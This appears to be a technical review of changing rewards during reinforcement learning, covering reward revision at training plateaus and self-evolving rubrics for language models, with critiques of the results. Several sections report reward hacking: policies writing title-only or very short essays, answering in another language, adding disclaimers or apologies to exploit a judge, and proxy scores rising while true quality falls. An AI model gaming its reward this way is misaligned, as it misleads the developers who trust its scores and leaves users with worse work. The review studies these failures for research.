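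They also took a trained team with 80% success, fixed the reward weights to match one of three instructions, and trained for another 5,000 episodes. Success fell to 0.5% or less under all three instructions, including the one to coordinate as a team. They attribute this to changing the reward late in training. But they ran no control that continued with the old reward weights, so a problem with restarting training could have caused the collapse.

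### What carries over to a stalled run

Li's system changed the reward in response to traffic, and the naive version in the cooperative games changed its weights every episode. Neither used stalled learning as the trigger. A supervisor that revises the reward only at a plateau would make far fewer changes, so these collapses are weak evidence against it. Even a single revision can still leave the learner with outdated values and labels, and a learner that has levelled off is more likely than most to have stopped exploring.

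The risk of changing the reward also depends on how well the learner already performs. A team stuck at 74% success can lose far more than one at 0.1%, but a supervisor checking only for a flat curve would treat both the same way.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, come closer to testing a change triggered by a plateau. Their simulated robots first trained only on the task, then on a reward that also penalised jerky or wasteful movement. The combined reward is

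r = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward,

with w at zero in the first stage. The second stage began when a line fitted to recent task rewards was nearly flat, provided that the robot was earning at least 1.5 times what a random policy earned. That condition prevents a switch before learning has begun.

On four manipulation tasks with a final w of 0.25, average success was 97.6%, compared with 62.1% for robots that trained on the combined reward from the start. On 12 other control tasks, the average task reward rose from 0.419 to 0.594. Switching at 500,000 or 1 million steps worked about as well as using the plateau test, so the test was not essential. Switching at 250,000 steps worked less well, but still better than skipping the first stage.

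These robots had levelled off after learning something useful, and the supervisor made their reward more demanding. A stuck learner needs the opposite kind of help. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) describes two robots that had learned to lift an object and carry it to its goal but struggled to lower it together. With no immediate reward for the next stage, the policy began to lose what it had learned. The system increased the reward for an earlier stage, and the robots got past the bottleneck. This was one representative training run, but it shows that revising the reward during training can help without destroying a policy's existing skills.

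### Slowing the change down

Holding the reward fixed within each phase gives the learner time to adapt and preserves a potential-based term's guarantee during that phase. But a useful revision has to wait for the next phase, and the reward then changes all at once.

Gradual changes are easier for a learner to follow. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* describes an error bound that depends on the sum of the squared changes in the target. Moving a target by 1 in a single step adds 1 to that sum, while moving it in ten steps of 0.1 adds only 0.1. Gradual change may also help preserve plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks can keep this ability when tasks change gradually, and that blending one task into the next reduces the damage from abrupt changes.

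The supervisor can average weights only if the old and new rewards have the same terms. If a language model has written a new reward program, the supervisor can instead compute both rewards and slowly shift from the old one to the new one. That requires running both programs, and the learner spends part of its training on a mixture that nobody designed. If the old reward contains a serious error, a slow transition also exposes the learner to that error for longer.

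In the robot experiments, Freitag and colleagues compared an immediate switch with transitions over 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps, and the longer ones did only slightly better. They suggest that speed mattered little because the combined reward still included the task reward, so what the robots had already learned remained useful. A revision that reverses the sign of a term may need more care.

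### Relabelling experience and refitting values

Relabelling recomputes stored rewards under the new reward function. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies on a reward model learned from preferences, and relabels every policy's buffer after each update to that model. Freitag and colleagues stored the task and behaviour rewards separately, so they needed only a weighted sum to recompute the rewards when w changed. Relabelling with a newly written term works only if the buffer holds every input that the term uses.

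Relabelling can also cause problems when one learner has to serve several weightings of its goals. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links relabelling to a loss of coverage across those weightings. Even with a single weighting, correct labels do not make old experience relevant. If the buffer is full of episodes the agent spent at the wall, it contains little information about what happens beyond the door.

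The value function needs updating too. One option is to keep the policy fixed for a while and train only the value function on the new reward. This uses environment steps or computation without improving the policy, but it avoids training the policy on badly wrong advantages.

When only the weights change, a separate value estimate for each reward term avoids most of that delay. For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted reward is the weighted sum of the values of its terms:

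V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + …

If the key term contributes 0.2 to a state's value and the goal term contributes 0.5, both with a weight of 1, the state's value is 0.7. Doubling the key term's weight immediately raises it to 0.9. The formula does not cover a new term, and all the separate estimates have to change once the policy changes.

The value function can also take a description of the current reward as an input. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) notes that a learner normally has no information about why, how or when its reward changed. The method trains an exploration policy whose reward depends on another value function, so it gives the learner a compact summary of that function. *Dual-Force* (2025) uses a pretrained encoder to turn each reward function into a short code, which both the policy and the value function receive.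 One network can then distinguish between rewards, but it has to learn how values depend on the code, and its estimates may still be poor for a very unfamiliar reward. Li proposed separate value functions for different traffic patterns but did not test them.

### Resetting the network or the buffer

Resets address lost plasticity. A full reset gives the learner a new network and trains it on the replay buffer, but *AltNet* notes that this causes sharp drops in performance. Resetting only the last layers keeps more of what the network has learned. Other methods replace individual neurons that contribute almost nothing.

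*Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) makes the change smaller still. It gives each neuron a usefulness score, which determines how far the neuron moves back towards a fresh state. In the settings chosen for a set of small Atari-like games, each neuron moved by at most 1% at each reset. ROSKA similarly mixes old and random parameters, but uses one proportion for the whole network. Partial resets reduce the risk of a sudden collapse, but they need a reliable way to identify neurons the learner can spare.

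Two studies tested resets when the reward changed, and their results differ. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the two-stage method, with four seeds on three control tasks. Resetting the networks at the switch substantially reduced performance, while emptying the replay buffer made little difference. In the 2026 study, with two seeds on two tasks, both resets made training less stable, but the learners eventually reached about the same performance as without a reset.

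The speed of the transition may explain the disagreement. In the earlier study, the full reward applied immediately, so a fresh network faced the same difficult problem as one trained on the full reward from the start. In the later study, the reward changed over 200,000 steps, so a fresh network had time to relearn the task first. The studies also used different algorithms, and two seeds are too few to settle the question.

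Both studies reset networks that had already learned something useful. They don't show how well a reset works when the old policy is the problem, as with a learner stuck at the wall. A reset is more likely to help in that case. They also compared relabelled experience with an empty buffer, not with a buffer that kept its old reward labels, so they cannot show how much harm relabelling prevents.

### How often the reward may change

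Keddouri and colleagues recommend an update budget, which sets how often the reward may change and how much smoothing to apply. Neither they nor Li tested enough intervals to determine the budget, but a run's settings give a rough minimum for the time between revisions. On Simple Spread, replacing the old buffer took 5,000 episodes, and a changed reward could take about as long to propagate through the value estimates. Waiting 5,000 to 10,000 episodes between revisions would allow at most 10 to 20 revisions in a run of 100,000 episodes.

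Without such a limit, a stagnation trigger can keep setting itself off. A revision temporarily lowers the success rate, so the window test finds no improvement and the supervisor revises the reward again before the learner has adapted. Li's detector had a minimum interval of 50 steps, which is far too short to prevent this. The supervisor should wait until the learner has had time to adapt, then restart its windows using only evaluations made after that point.

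A long wait also leaves a bad revision in place longer. Saving the policy, value function and buffer before each change lets the supervisor restore them if performance collapses. A validation gate reduces the risk further, but its trials must last longer than the initial drop in performance. Otherwise the old reward has an advantage, because the learner's value estimates already fit it.

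## Revising the scoring rubric when a language model's scores saturate

Many language model tasks, such as writing essays or giving medical advice, have no answer that a program can check. To train a model on these tasks, developers can give a judge model a rubric, which is a weighted list of written criteria, and use the judge's score as the reward. In a common version, the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

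Suppose an essay rubric gives 0.4 for a clear thesis, 0.4 for evidence and 0.2 for answering an objection. Early in training, eight essays on one question might score anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so GRPO can reinforce the higher-scoring ones. Once the model reliably meets all three criteria, every essay scores 1.0 and all the group's advantages are zero, even if some essays are much better than others.

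Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoRubrics* that a rubric can also be too strict at first, so that nearly all early answers score low. But in the training runs that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, saturation was far more common than uniformly low scores. Among the groups whose answers all received the same score, 95.5% scored 0.8 or above and 2.2% scored 0.2 or below.

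The RACE method revises the rubrics when it detects saturation. Qwen3-8B is both the policy, which answers prompts, and the rubric generator, which writes a separate rubric for each prompt. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores the answers using the rubric, and its parameters never change. Training alternates between policy phases, which improve the answers, and rubric phases, which improve the rubrics.

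Chen and colleagues first tried alternating on a fixed schedule and tested the model on the same 100 prompts every 200 steps. The share of prompts whose eight answers all received the same score was 32% at step 200, fell to between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and then rose to 44% at step 1,000. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000. The rise to 44% could be partly chance because the test used only 100 prompts, but regular revisions clearly did not eliminate saturation.

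### Uniform answers or a worn-out rubric

Eight answers can score alike because they are nearly the same answer, or because the rubric ignores the differences between them. A new rubric is useful only if there are differences to reward. RACE therefore checks each group of answers in two steps:

1. It calls the scores flat if their standard deviation is at most 0.03, or if at least 70% of the pairs of answers are tied within a small tolerance.
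2. If the scores are flat, it measures how varied the answers are, using the share of distinct three-token sequences and the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meaning. If both are low, it ignores the group. Otherwise it blames the rubric and stores an example for the next rubric phase.

The policy trains only on groups whose scores are not flat. The table applies these rules to a small invented batch.

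| Group | Eight scores | Standard deviation | Tied pairs | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, varied answers | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.139 | 11% | Train the policy |
| B, near-copies | All 0.90 | 0 | 100% | Ignore |
| C, varied answers | Six at 0.90, two at 0.92 | 0.009 | 57% | Blame the rubric |
| D, varied answers | Seven at 0.90, one at 0.30 | 0.198 | 75% | Blame the rubric |

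Group D shows a weakness in the tie rule. One answer is clearly worse than the others, which is useful information for GRPO, but 21 of the 28 pairs are tied, so RACE withholds the group from policy training. The same would happen to a group with one excellent answer and seven mediocre ones.

The check for near-copies has the opposite problem: it can almost never detect them. The listed threshold for the share of distinct three-token sequences is 0.05. If a model gives exactly the same answer eight times, and no sequence repeats within that answer, the share is 0.125, well above the threshold. RACE would therefore classify this as a rubric failure, even though the texts are identical. The check would detect copies only if the answer itself were very repetitive. Chen and colleagues do not report how many groups fell into each class, so the distinction between uniform answers and a failed rubric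 may have made little difference in practice.

### The trigger, the rubric phase and the plateau test

To decide when to start a rubric phase, RACE measures the share of saturated groups in each batch. A group is saturated if its standard deviation is at most 0.06 and its mean score is high. If "high" means at least 0.8, groups B and C are saturated and A and D are not, so the saturated share f is 0.5. RACE smooths this share over successive batches:

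f̂ₜ = αfₜ + (1 − α)f̂ₜ₋₁.

The method starts a rubric phase when f̂, a moving average of the fraction of saturated groups in each batch, reaches a threshold, initially 0.40. The paper gives no value for α, the weight on the newest batch. If f̂ starts at zero and half the groups in every batch are saturated, f̂ reaches 0.40 on step 16 with α at 0.1 and on step 32 with α at 0.05.

RACE resets f̂ to zero at the start of every policy phase, so the trigger works partly as a timer. If the saturated share stayed constant at 0.5, a rubric phase would still start every 16 steps.

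The rubric phase uses examples from the groups whose rubrics failed. Each example consists of a prompt, the answers that scored highest and lowest under the old rubric, and the margin m_old between their scores. RACE keeps up to 2,048 examples and discards the oldest first. In each training step, the generator writes eight new rubrics for each of 64 prompts, and the judge scores the stored pair under each rubric. If m is the higher-ranked answer's new score minus the lower-ranked one's, the rubric's reward is

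S = m / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1.

Group C supplies a pair with scores of 0.92 and 0.90, so m_old is 0.02 and the divisor is 0.05. Three possible rubrics would earn the following rewards:

| New scores for the pair | New margin | Rubric's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 0.85 and 0.60 | 0.25 | 1 (limited from 5) |
| 0.70 and 0.80 | −0.10 | −1 (limited from −2) |

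GRPO then makes rubrics like the second more likely. But the limit of 1 is a low target. For this pair, a margin of 0.05 earns the full reward, but eight scores within 0.05 of one another have a standard deviation of at most 0.025, which RACE would still classify as flat.

RACE ends a rubric phase and returns to training the policy when the rubric reward plateaus. It tests for a plateau by comparing the average reward in consecutive five-step windows, with a threshold of 0.005, so averages of 0.409 and then 0.412 would end the phase. The test needs ten steps of data, so every rubric phase lasts at least that long. The new generator then writes the rubrics for the next policy phase, but RACE does not check whether they improve the policy before using them.

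### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Fixed thresholds may stop working well as the scores change, so RACE adjusts them during training. One controller targets policy phases of about 25 steps and rubric phases of about 12. If recent policy phases were longer than 25 steps, it lowers the saturation threshold so that the next rubric phase starts sooner. If recent rubric phases were longer than 12 steps, it raises the gain required for a rubric phase to continue.

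Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. Chen and colleagues suggest that an improving policy saturates its rubrics sooner, which may be right, but the controller was also adjusting phase lengths towards 25 steps. The whole run had 500 policy steps and 200 rubric steps, or about 20 rubric phases of roughly ten steps each, so most rubric phases must have ended almost as soon as the plateau test allowed.

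A second controller has a target of setting aside 20% of groups as flat. When the share is higher, it lowers the standard-deviation threshold and raises the tie threshold so that fewer groups count as flat. But groups with exactly equal scores always count as flat, and they made up at least 22.4% of groups in every period that Chen and colleagues report. The controller therefore cannot reach its target and keeps tightening the thresholds. With the listed settings and the overall exact-tie rate of 24.5%, the standard-deviation threshold would fall from 0.03 to zero within about 90 policy steps. After that, only exactly tied groups would meet it.

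### What RACE gained

Chen and colleagues trained on prompts from a public collection covering conversation, mathematics, code and other tasks, and tested the policy on eight benchmarks. RACE averaged 73.0. EvoLM, which alternates between 50-step policy and rubric phases, averaged 71.3, and a policy trained on fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1 averaged 71.0. Training with a scalar reward model, which gives a single score without written criteria, averaged 63.5.

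RACE beat EvoLM on all eight benchmarks, but its gain was only 0.1 points on grade-school mathematics, compared with 4.7 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. BBH accounted for about a third of the total improvement. The comparison leaves out four of EvoLM's 12 original benchmarks, including the code test on which EvoLM had its largest advantage over other methods. In a separate comparison on another of the four, a test of following instructions, RACE scored 78.2 and EvoLM 77.6.

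The RACE results come from three runs, but Chen and colleagues don't report how much the runs differed. They took the baseline scores from earlier reports instead of rerunning those methods. A gap of 1.7 points could be real, but we can't tell from these figures how often it would appear by chance.

They also tested versions of RACE with one part changed. The last column shows how often a judge using the rubrics agreed with the reference labels in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

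| Version | Policy average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Thresholds fixed at their starting values | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| Phases of random length | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Rubrics trained on uniformly sampled data | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Policy also trained on flat groups | 70.8 | 48.7 |

Responding to saturation appears to add 1.6 points over random timing. Fixed phases did no better, but they were twice as long as RACE's policy phases and about five times as long as its rubric phases. Because the two roles share parameters, 300 extra rubric steps also change the policy. The comparison lacks a fixed schedule of 25 policy steps and 12 rubric steps. If that schedule scored close to 73.0, the phase lengths would explain the gain and the trigger would be unnecessary.

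The scores of the partial versions are also odd. RACE with fixed phases still filters out flat groups and trains on failed rubrics, but it averages 71.3, the same as EvoLM. RACE with the trigger but no filtering scored 70.8, slightly below EvoLM. Either the trigger and the filtering help only when used together, or differences this small are within the noise.

The results also depend on the controllers' targets. Changing the target phase lengths to 10 and 5 steps reduced the average to 71.4, and so did lowering the target for flat groups from 20% to 10%. About two-thirds of the second drop came from BBH, where the score fell from 72.3 to 63.8. RACE barely beats EvoLM with either of these settings, so even with self-adjusting thresholds, someone still has to tune the targets.

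RACE slowed saturation but did not reverse it. Throughout training, the share of groups with exactly tied scores stayed between 22% and 29%, and in about three-quarters of groups every answer scored 0.8 or above. The average standard deviation of scores within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064, so the rubrics became slightly less able to separate answers.

### Who checks the criteria?

In RACE, the same model writes the criteria and is graded by them. The generator earns its reward for separating two answers, not for giving high scores, so it has no direct incentive to write easy criteria. But both roles could make the same mistakes. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, RACE's trained generator wrote a rubric that specified the correct answer, 144. If the model had got 140 instead, it would probably have put that in the rubric, and a judge with 1.7 billion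 parameters might well have marked correct answers wrong.

The stored pairs have a more serious flaw, because the failed rubric also determines which answer in each pair counts as better. Suppose it scored a padded essay at 0.92 and a concise, better one at 0.90. A new rubric that correctly scored the concise essay 0.10 higher would receive −1, the lowest possible reward, while one that widened the padded essay's lead would receive up to 1. RACE can therefore amplify the old rubric's preferences but cannot correct them. When all eight scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the "better" answer, and the generator trains on an arbitrary order. These errors should largely cancel out over many prompts, unlike a consistent preference for padding.

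Only 5.23% of the examples that Chen and colleagues analysed had an old margin below 0.025. This is puzzling, because nearly all would have had a margin of zero if the stored examples came mainly from exactly tied groups. Perhaps many came from groups like D, where one answer's score differed from the rest and the old rubric's ordering was more trustworthy. The flaw would then be less damaging, but much of the rubric training would have used rubrics that had not really failed.

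Outside tests are somewhat reassuring. RACE agreed with RewardBench 2 more often than EvoLM did (49.2% against 46.0%), although agreement fell from 43.5% to 41.6% on safety questions. On JudgeBench, a similar test, Chen and colleagues report 35.0% for RACE and 32.2% for EvoLM. But the original EvoLM paper reports 44.4% for its own rubrics with the same judge, which suggests that the RACE comparison used a weak reproduction of EvoLM.

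Saturation also does not prove that the rubric needs changing. If all eight answers to the rectangle problem are correct and clearly explained, they should get equal scores. RACE would still train the generator to find a difference, and the policy might then learn a preferred layout in its next phase. Chen and colleagues did not measure reward hacking directly, so their benchmark scores are the main evidence that this did not happen on a large scale.

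### EvoLM's fixed phases

RACE replaces the fixed schedule from *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), which used the same policy and judge models. EvoLM pairs a current answer with one that the policy gave to the same prompt 20 to 100 steps earlier. It always ranks the newer answer higher, so the failed rubric does not affect the order, and it rewards the generator for rubrics that agree with this ranking. But this method assumes that the policy is improving. If the policy has learned a trick that fools the judge, the newer answer contains the trick and the generator learns to write rubrics that reward it.

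EvoLM's rubrics became much more concrete during training. Short labels such as "Keyword Frequency" fell from 21.9% of the untrained model's criteria to 0.3% of the trained model's. The average criterion grew from 59 to 112 characters between steps 100 and 1,000, because the generator learned to spell out what the judge should look for. For the rectangle problem, the generator put 80% of the weight on the answer being 144. A small judge can check a number far more reliably than a proof, but with this weighting, a badly reasoned answer with the right number scores at least 0.8.

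Phase length made little difference. With phases of 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, the policy averaged 67.9, 68.5, 68.6, 69.3 and 68.7 respectively on 12 benchmarks. Training the generator first and then freezing it gave up to 68.3, so revising the rubrics during policy training added only about one point. EvoLM also discards groups with identical scores and samples new ones until it has enough groups with differing scores, which may have reduced the harm from saturation. A better trigger for revising the rubrics would help less in a system that already does this.

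The generator can produce malformed rubrics when its reward doesn't cover formatting. When Li and colleagues rewarded it only for ranking pairs correctly, the share of rubrics in the required format fell from above 85% to 23%. Adding a reward for correct formatting raised this to 99%. But the policy trained with mostly malformed rubrics averaged 69.5, slightly more than the main version's 69.3. Rubric quality may therefore affect the policy less than is assumed in these papers.

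Li and colleagues' scalar reward model had by far the best score on RewardBench 2, 86.4%, but produced the weakest policy, with an average of 59.7. They think this was reward hacking, with the policy learning to exploit the model's errors, but they did not examine the policy's answers for exploits. The result fits a point made in *EvoRS* (2026), that a reward has to be tested on the answers a policy produces during training, because accuracy on a fixed set of answers may not carry over to them.

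### Revising at every step

EvoRubrics trains the policy and the rubric generator together, without separate phases. The two share a base model but have separate adapters, small sets of trainable parameters, so training one does not overwrite the other. At each step, the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the generator writes several rubrics. A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics, which reduces the influence of any one bad rubric.

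The generator's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- the standard deviation of the scores its rubric gives;
- the variety of its criteria;
- the rubric's similarity to a reference rubric written in advance;
- how much the answers improve, according to the reference rubric, when the policy revises them using the new one.

The reference rubric matters because the standard deviation measures how far apart the scores are, not whether better answers score higher. If half the answers to a medical question begin with a greeting, a criterion that rewards greetings perfectly separates those answers from the rest.

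Ding and colleagues tested a self-supervised version, which has no reference, on a model with 4 billion parameters. In this version, the new rubric also measures the improvement it produces. A criterion such as "ends with a disclaimer" can then earn a high reward, because the policy only has to add a disclaimer. The table gives the percentage of available points on two medical tests and the percentage of instructions followed completely on a general test.

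| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics without a reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |

Training used HealthBench questions. Without a reference, the model improved greatly on held-out questions from that benchmark but became much worse on the other two tests. This is consistent with the model learning narrow habits that its own rubrics rewarded, although Ding and colleagues did not check for specific exploits. Fixed rubrics caused a similar loss, so keeping the rubric unchanged does not prevent the problem. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they warn that the policy may exploit quirks in the learned rubrics and that a shared base model may amplify biases.

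Updating the rubrics accounted for only part of the improvement. A version whose generator never changed still did better than the fixed reference rubrics, though worse than the full method.

### Criteria that must predict the right answer

When problems have checkable answers, the criteria can be tested against those answers. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, did this with RLCER, a method that rewards a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. One model solves mathematics problems and also proposes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding digressions. The model trains in both roles at every step.

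RLCER counts a criterion only if some attempts at the problem meet it and others do not, and if meeting it has a correlation of more than 0.2 with getting the right answer. For example, if four of eight attempts are correct, and three correct attempts and one wrong one meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts. A criterion that all eight attempts meet has saturated, and RLCER drops it immediately. The model is rewarded for the share of its proposed criteria that count, so it has to keep finding new ones as its reasoning improves.

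Some useless criteria pass the test because it uses so few attempts. A criterion that is unrelated to correctness and applies to four of the eight attempts has a 24% chance of passing.

The reward limits the damage a bad criterion can do, because no rubric can make a wrong answer outscore a right one. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the rubric's criteria add between 0 and 1, so a wrong answer totals at most 0 and a right one at least 1.

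RLCER raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 46.9 with answer rewards alone to 48.3 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 42.1 to 42.9 for the 4-billion-parameter model. When Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for proposing useful criteria, the rubrics became easier and easier for the policy to satisfy, as one would expect from saturation. With that reward in place, the rubric score became harder to earn as training went on, and the criteria correlated more strongly with correct answers. This is good evidence that the criteria kept up with the policy, but they did not test directly for reward hacking. The method also needs problems with known answers.

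### A second model that rewrites the judge's prompt

The clearest evidence on reward hacking comes from *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), uses a second language model to revise the rubric instead of training a rubric generator. The second model reads a sample of recent answers, their scores and the current rubric, looks for loopholes and scoring errors, and rewrites the judge's prompt. For essay writing, it did this every 10 batches (640 essays), or 40 times in one training run. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters, and the judge and the second model had 32 or 72 billion.

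Training collapsed with a 72-billion-parameter judge and a fixed prompt written by experts. The policy often wrote only a title, and the judge still often gave these responses 4 or 5 out of 5. Kim and colleagues repeated the run twice and it failed both times, but they used the same random seed, so the repeats were not independent tests. The expert prompt worked reasonably well with the smaller judge, and training with a simple fixed prompt did not collapse with either judge.

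MPO's own policies also exploited the rubric at times, by writing only titles, giving very short answers, or answering in Chinese. The second model detected this and changed the rubric, and training recovered. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, essays from the best MPO policy had an Elo rating of 1244, against 1111 for the simple fixed prompt with the same judge. That difference corresponds to winning about 68% of the time. MPO also beat a prompt that researchers had refined over more than 60 training runs.

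The same essays scored lower under later rubrics because those rubrics were more detailed and stricter. The raw training reward rose anyway, partly because the revisions added criteria and widened the scoring ranges. Kim and colleagues therefore also divided each score by the maximum possible score, which makes scores from different rubrics easier to compare.

A mistake in a shared prompt can affect every answer that the judge scores afterwards. However, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, people can inspect a text prompt, compare its versions and restore an earlier one. That is much harder with a rubric generator whose behaviour depends on billions of parameters.

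Most meaningful changes came in the first 5 to 10 revisions, and the remaining 30 or so were minor. Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting the timing to the state of training, as RACE's trigger is meant to do. But the trigger alone would not have fixed the title-only essays. If all eight answers were titles with high scores, RACE could detect saturation, but its stored pair would contain two titles and no essay. EvoLM might compare a title with an older, complete essay, but it would label the title better because it was newer. MPO's second model could detect the problem because it read the task description alongside the answers.

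## Comparison with fixed rewards and learned reward models

The two main alternatives to having a supervisor change the reward are writing a fixed reward by hand and training a reward model to predict human judgements. The three approaches differ in what information and resources they need, who can check the reward, how they fail and how easily other researchers can repeat a run.

### The revisions behind a fixed reward

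A handwritten reward requires a designer who knows the task and a way to measure every term. It takes very little compute, and anyone who reads code can see what it rewards. Predicting which behaviour would earn the most reward is harder. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) provides a partial check with a metric that compares how a reward function and a person rank sets of behaviour. The reliability of this check depends on the quality of the person's stated preferences.

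Researchers have often revised a "fixed" reward several times before the training run they publish. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed the rewards in their papers on self-driving cars. The replies covered eight papers, and in every case the researchers had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In a later survey for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% of 24 experts said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

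In practice, many fixed rewards come from a person revising the reward between runs, so any comparison of the training required should include the discarded runs. If a designer tries four rewards in full-length runs and publishes the last, finding that reward took four times as much training as the published run alone. LLM-ALSO needed nearly six times the training of a single run on the task reward, but the difference looks smaller when the designer's discarded runs are counted.

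A fixed reward function gives the same behaviour the same reward in every run, which makes runs easy to compare. Other researchers need the full details to make such comparisons, but of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

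Booth and colleagues studied the effects of trial and error in a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The learner can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on every step. The task criterion is how many of 200 steps the learner spends not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

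One study trained Q-learning agents under 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by task performance, then changed one setting and ranked them again. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. Across four algorithms and 107 functions, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Each ranking used only ten runs per function, so noise may explain some of the disagreement, but a reward function that works well with one algorithm cannot be assumed to work well with another.

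In Booth and colleagues' second experiment, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Each person tried 4.1 rewards on average. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the final reward was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant chose −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under that reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. Most participants had rated how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up over time.

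The study also found that 68% of the participants it could assess had overfitted their reward to an algorithm, but this figure is less convincing. The study counted a reward as overfitted if, under any of three standard algorithms, another of the participant's attempts beat it by 20,000 well-fed steps over 5,000 episodes, which is only four steps per episode. In the first experiment, one reward scored about 232,000 in ten runs and about 139,000 in thirty more, so some participants may have crossed the threshold by chance.

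A supervisor can overfit too, because it adjusts the reward to one learner at one stage of training. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task (the task criterion) and once to help the algorithm learn (the training reward). This allows a fair comparison between algorithms with different training rewards.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise a good answer without being able to write a formula for one. To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The usual training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has the same form as the formula Zeng and Xu used to refit their rewards. If R is the reward model's score, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

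P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a))).

Training minimises −log P(chosen ≻ rejected), averaged over the recorded pairs. Suppose the model scores two answers 2.0 and 0.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the person chose the first answer and 1.70 if they chose the second, in which case training changes the scores much more.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 from one reward model is not comparable with a 3 from another. Researchers need an independent evaluator to compare policies trained on different reward models.

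Reward models are also hard to inspect because they give scores without reasons. Testing them on examples reveals only the faults that those examples expose. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this, and training collapsed. Written rubrics are easier to check, and RACE's rubrics also produced a better policy than a scalar reward model did.

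### Why accuracy falls during training

Suppose 1% of the answers in the original comparisons contain an apology. If the reward model overrates apologies, its average loss hardly changes, so training does little to correct the error. But once the policy apologises in 90% of its answers, the same error affects almost every reward.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model may judge the trained policy's answers badly even if it learns from unlimited human comparisons of the original model's answers. This can happen when the network cannot match human judgement everywhere, because training then selects the parameters that best fit the original model's answers.

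Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of reward model overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. Overoptimisation appeared when they trained policies on a smaller model's scores: those scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

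They plotted the scores against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. A divergence of 10 means that the policy's typical answer is about 22,000 times likelier than before training. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score's gain under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The whole gain has disappeared when d is e times as large, or when the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, for example, the gain peaks at 3.1 at a divergence of 106 and returns to zero at 786.

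Training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula fits the win rates of these methods.

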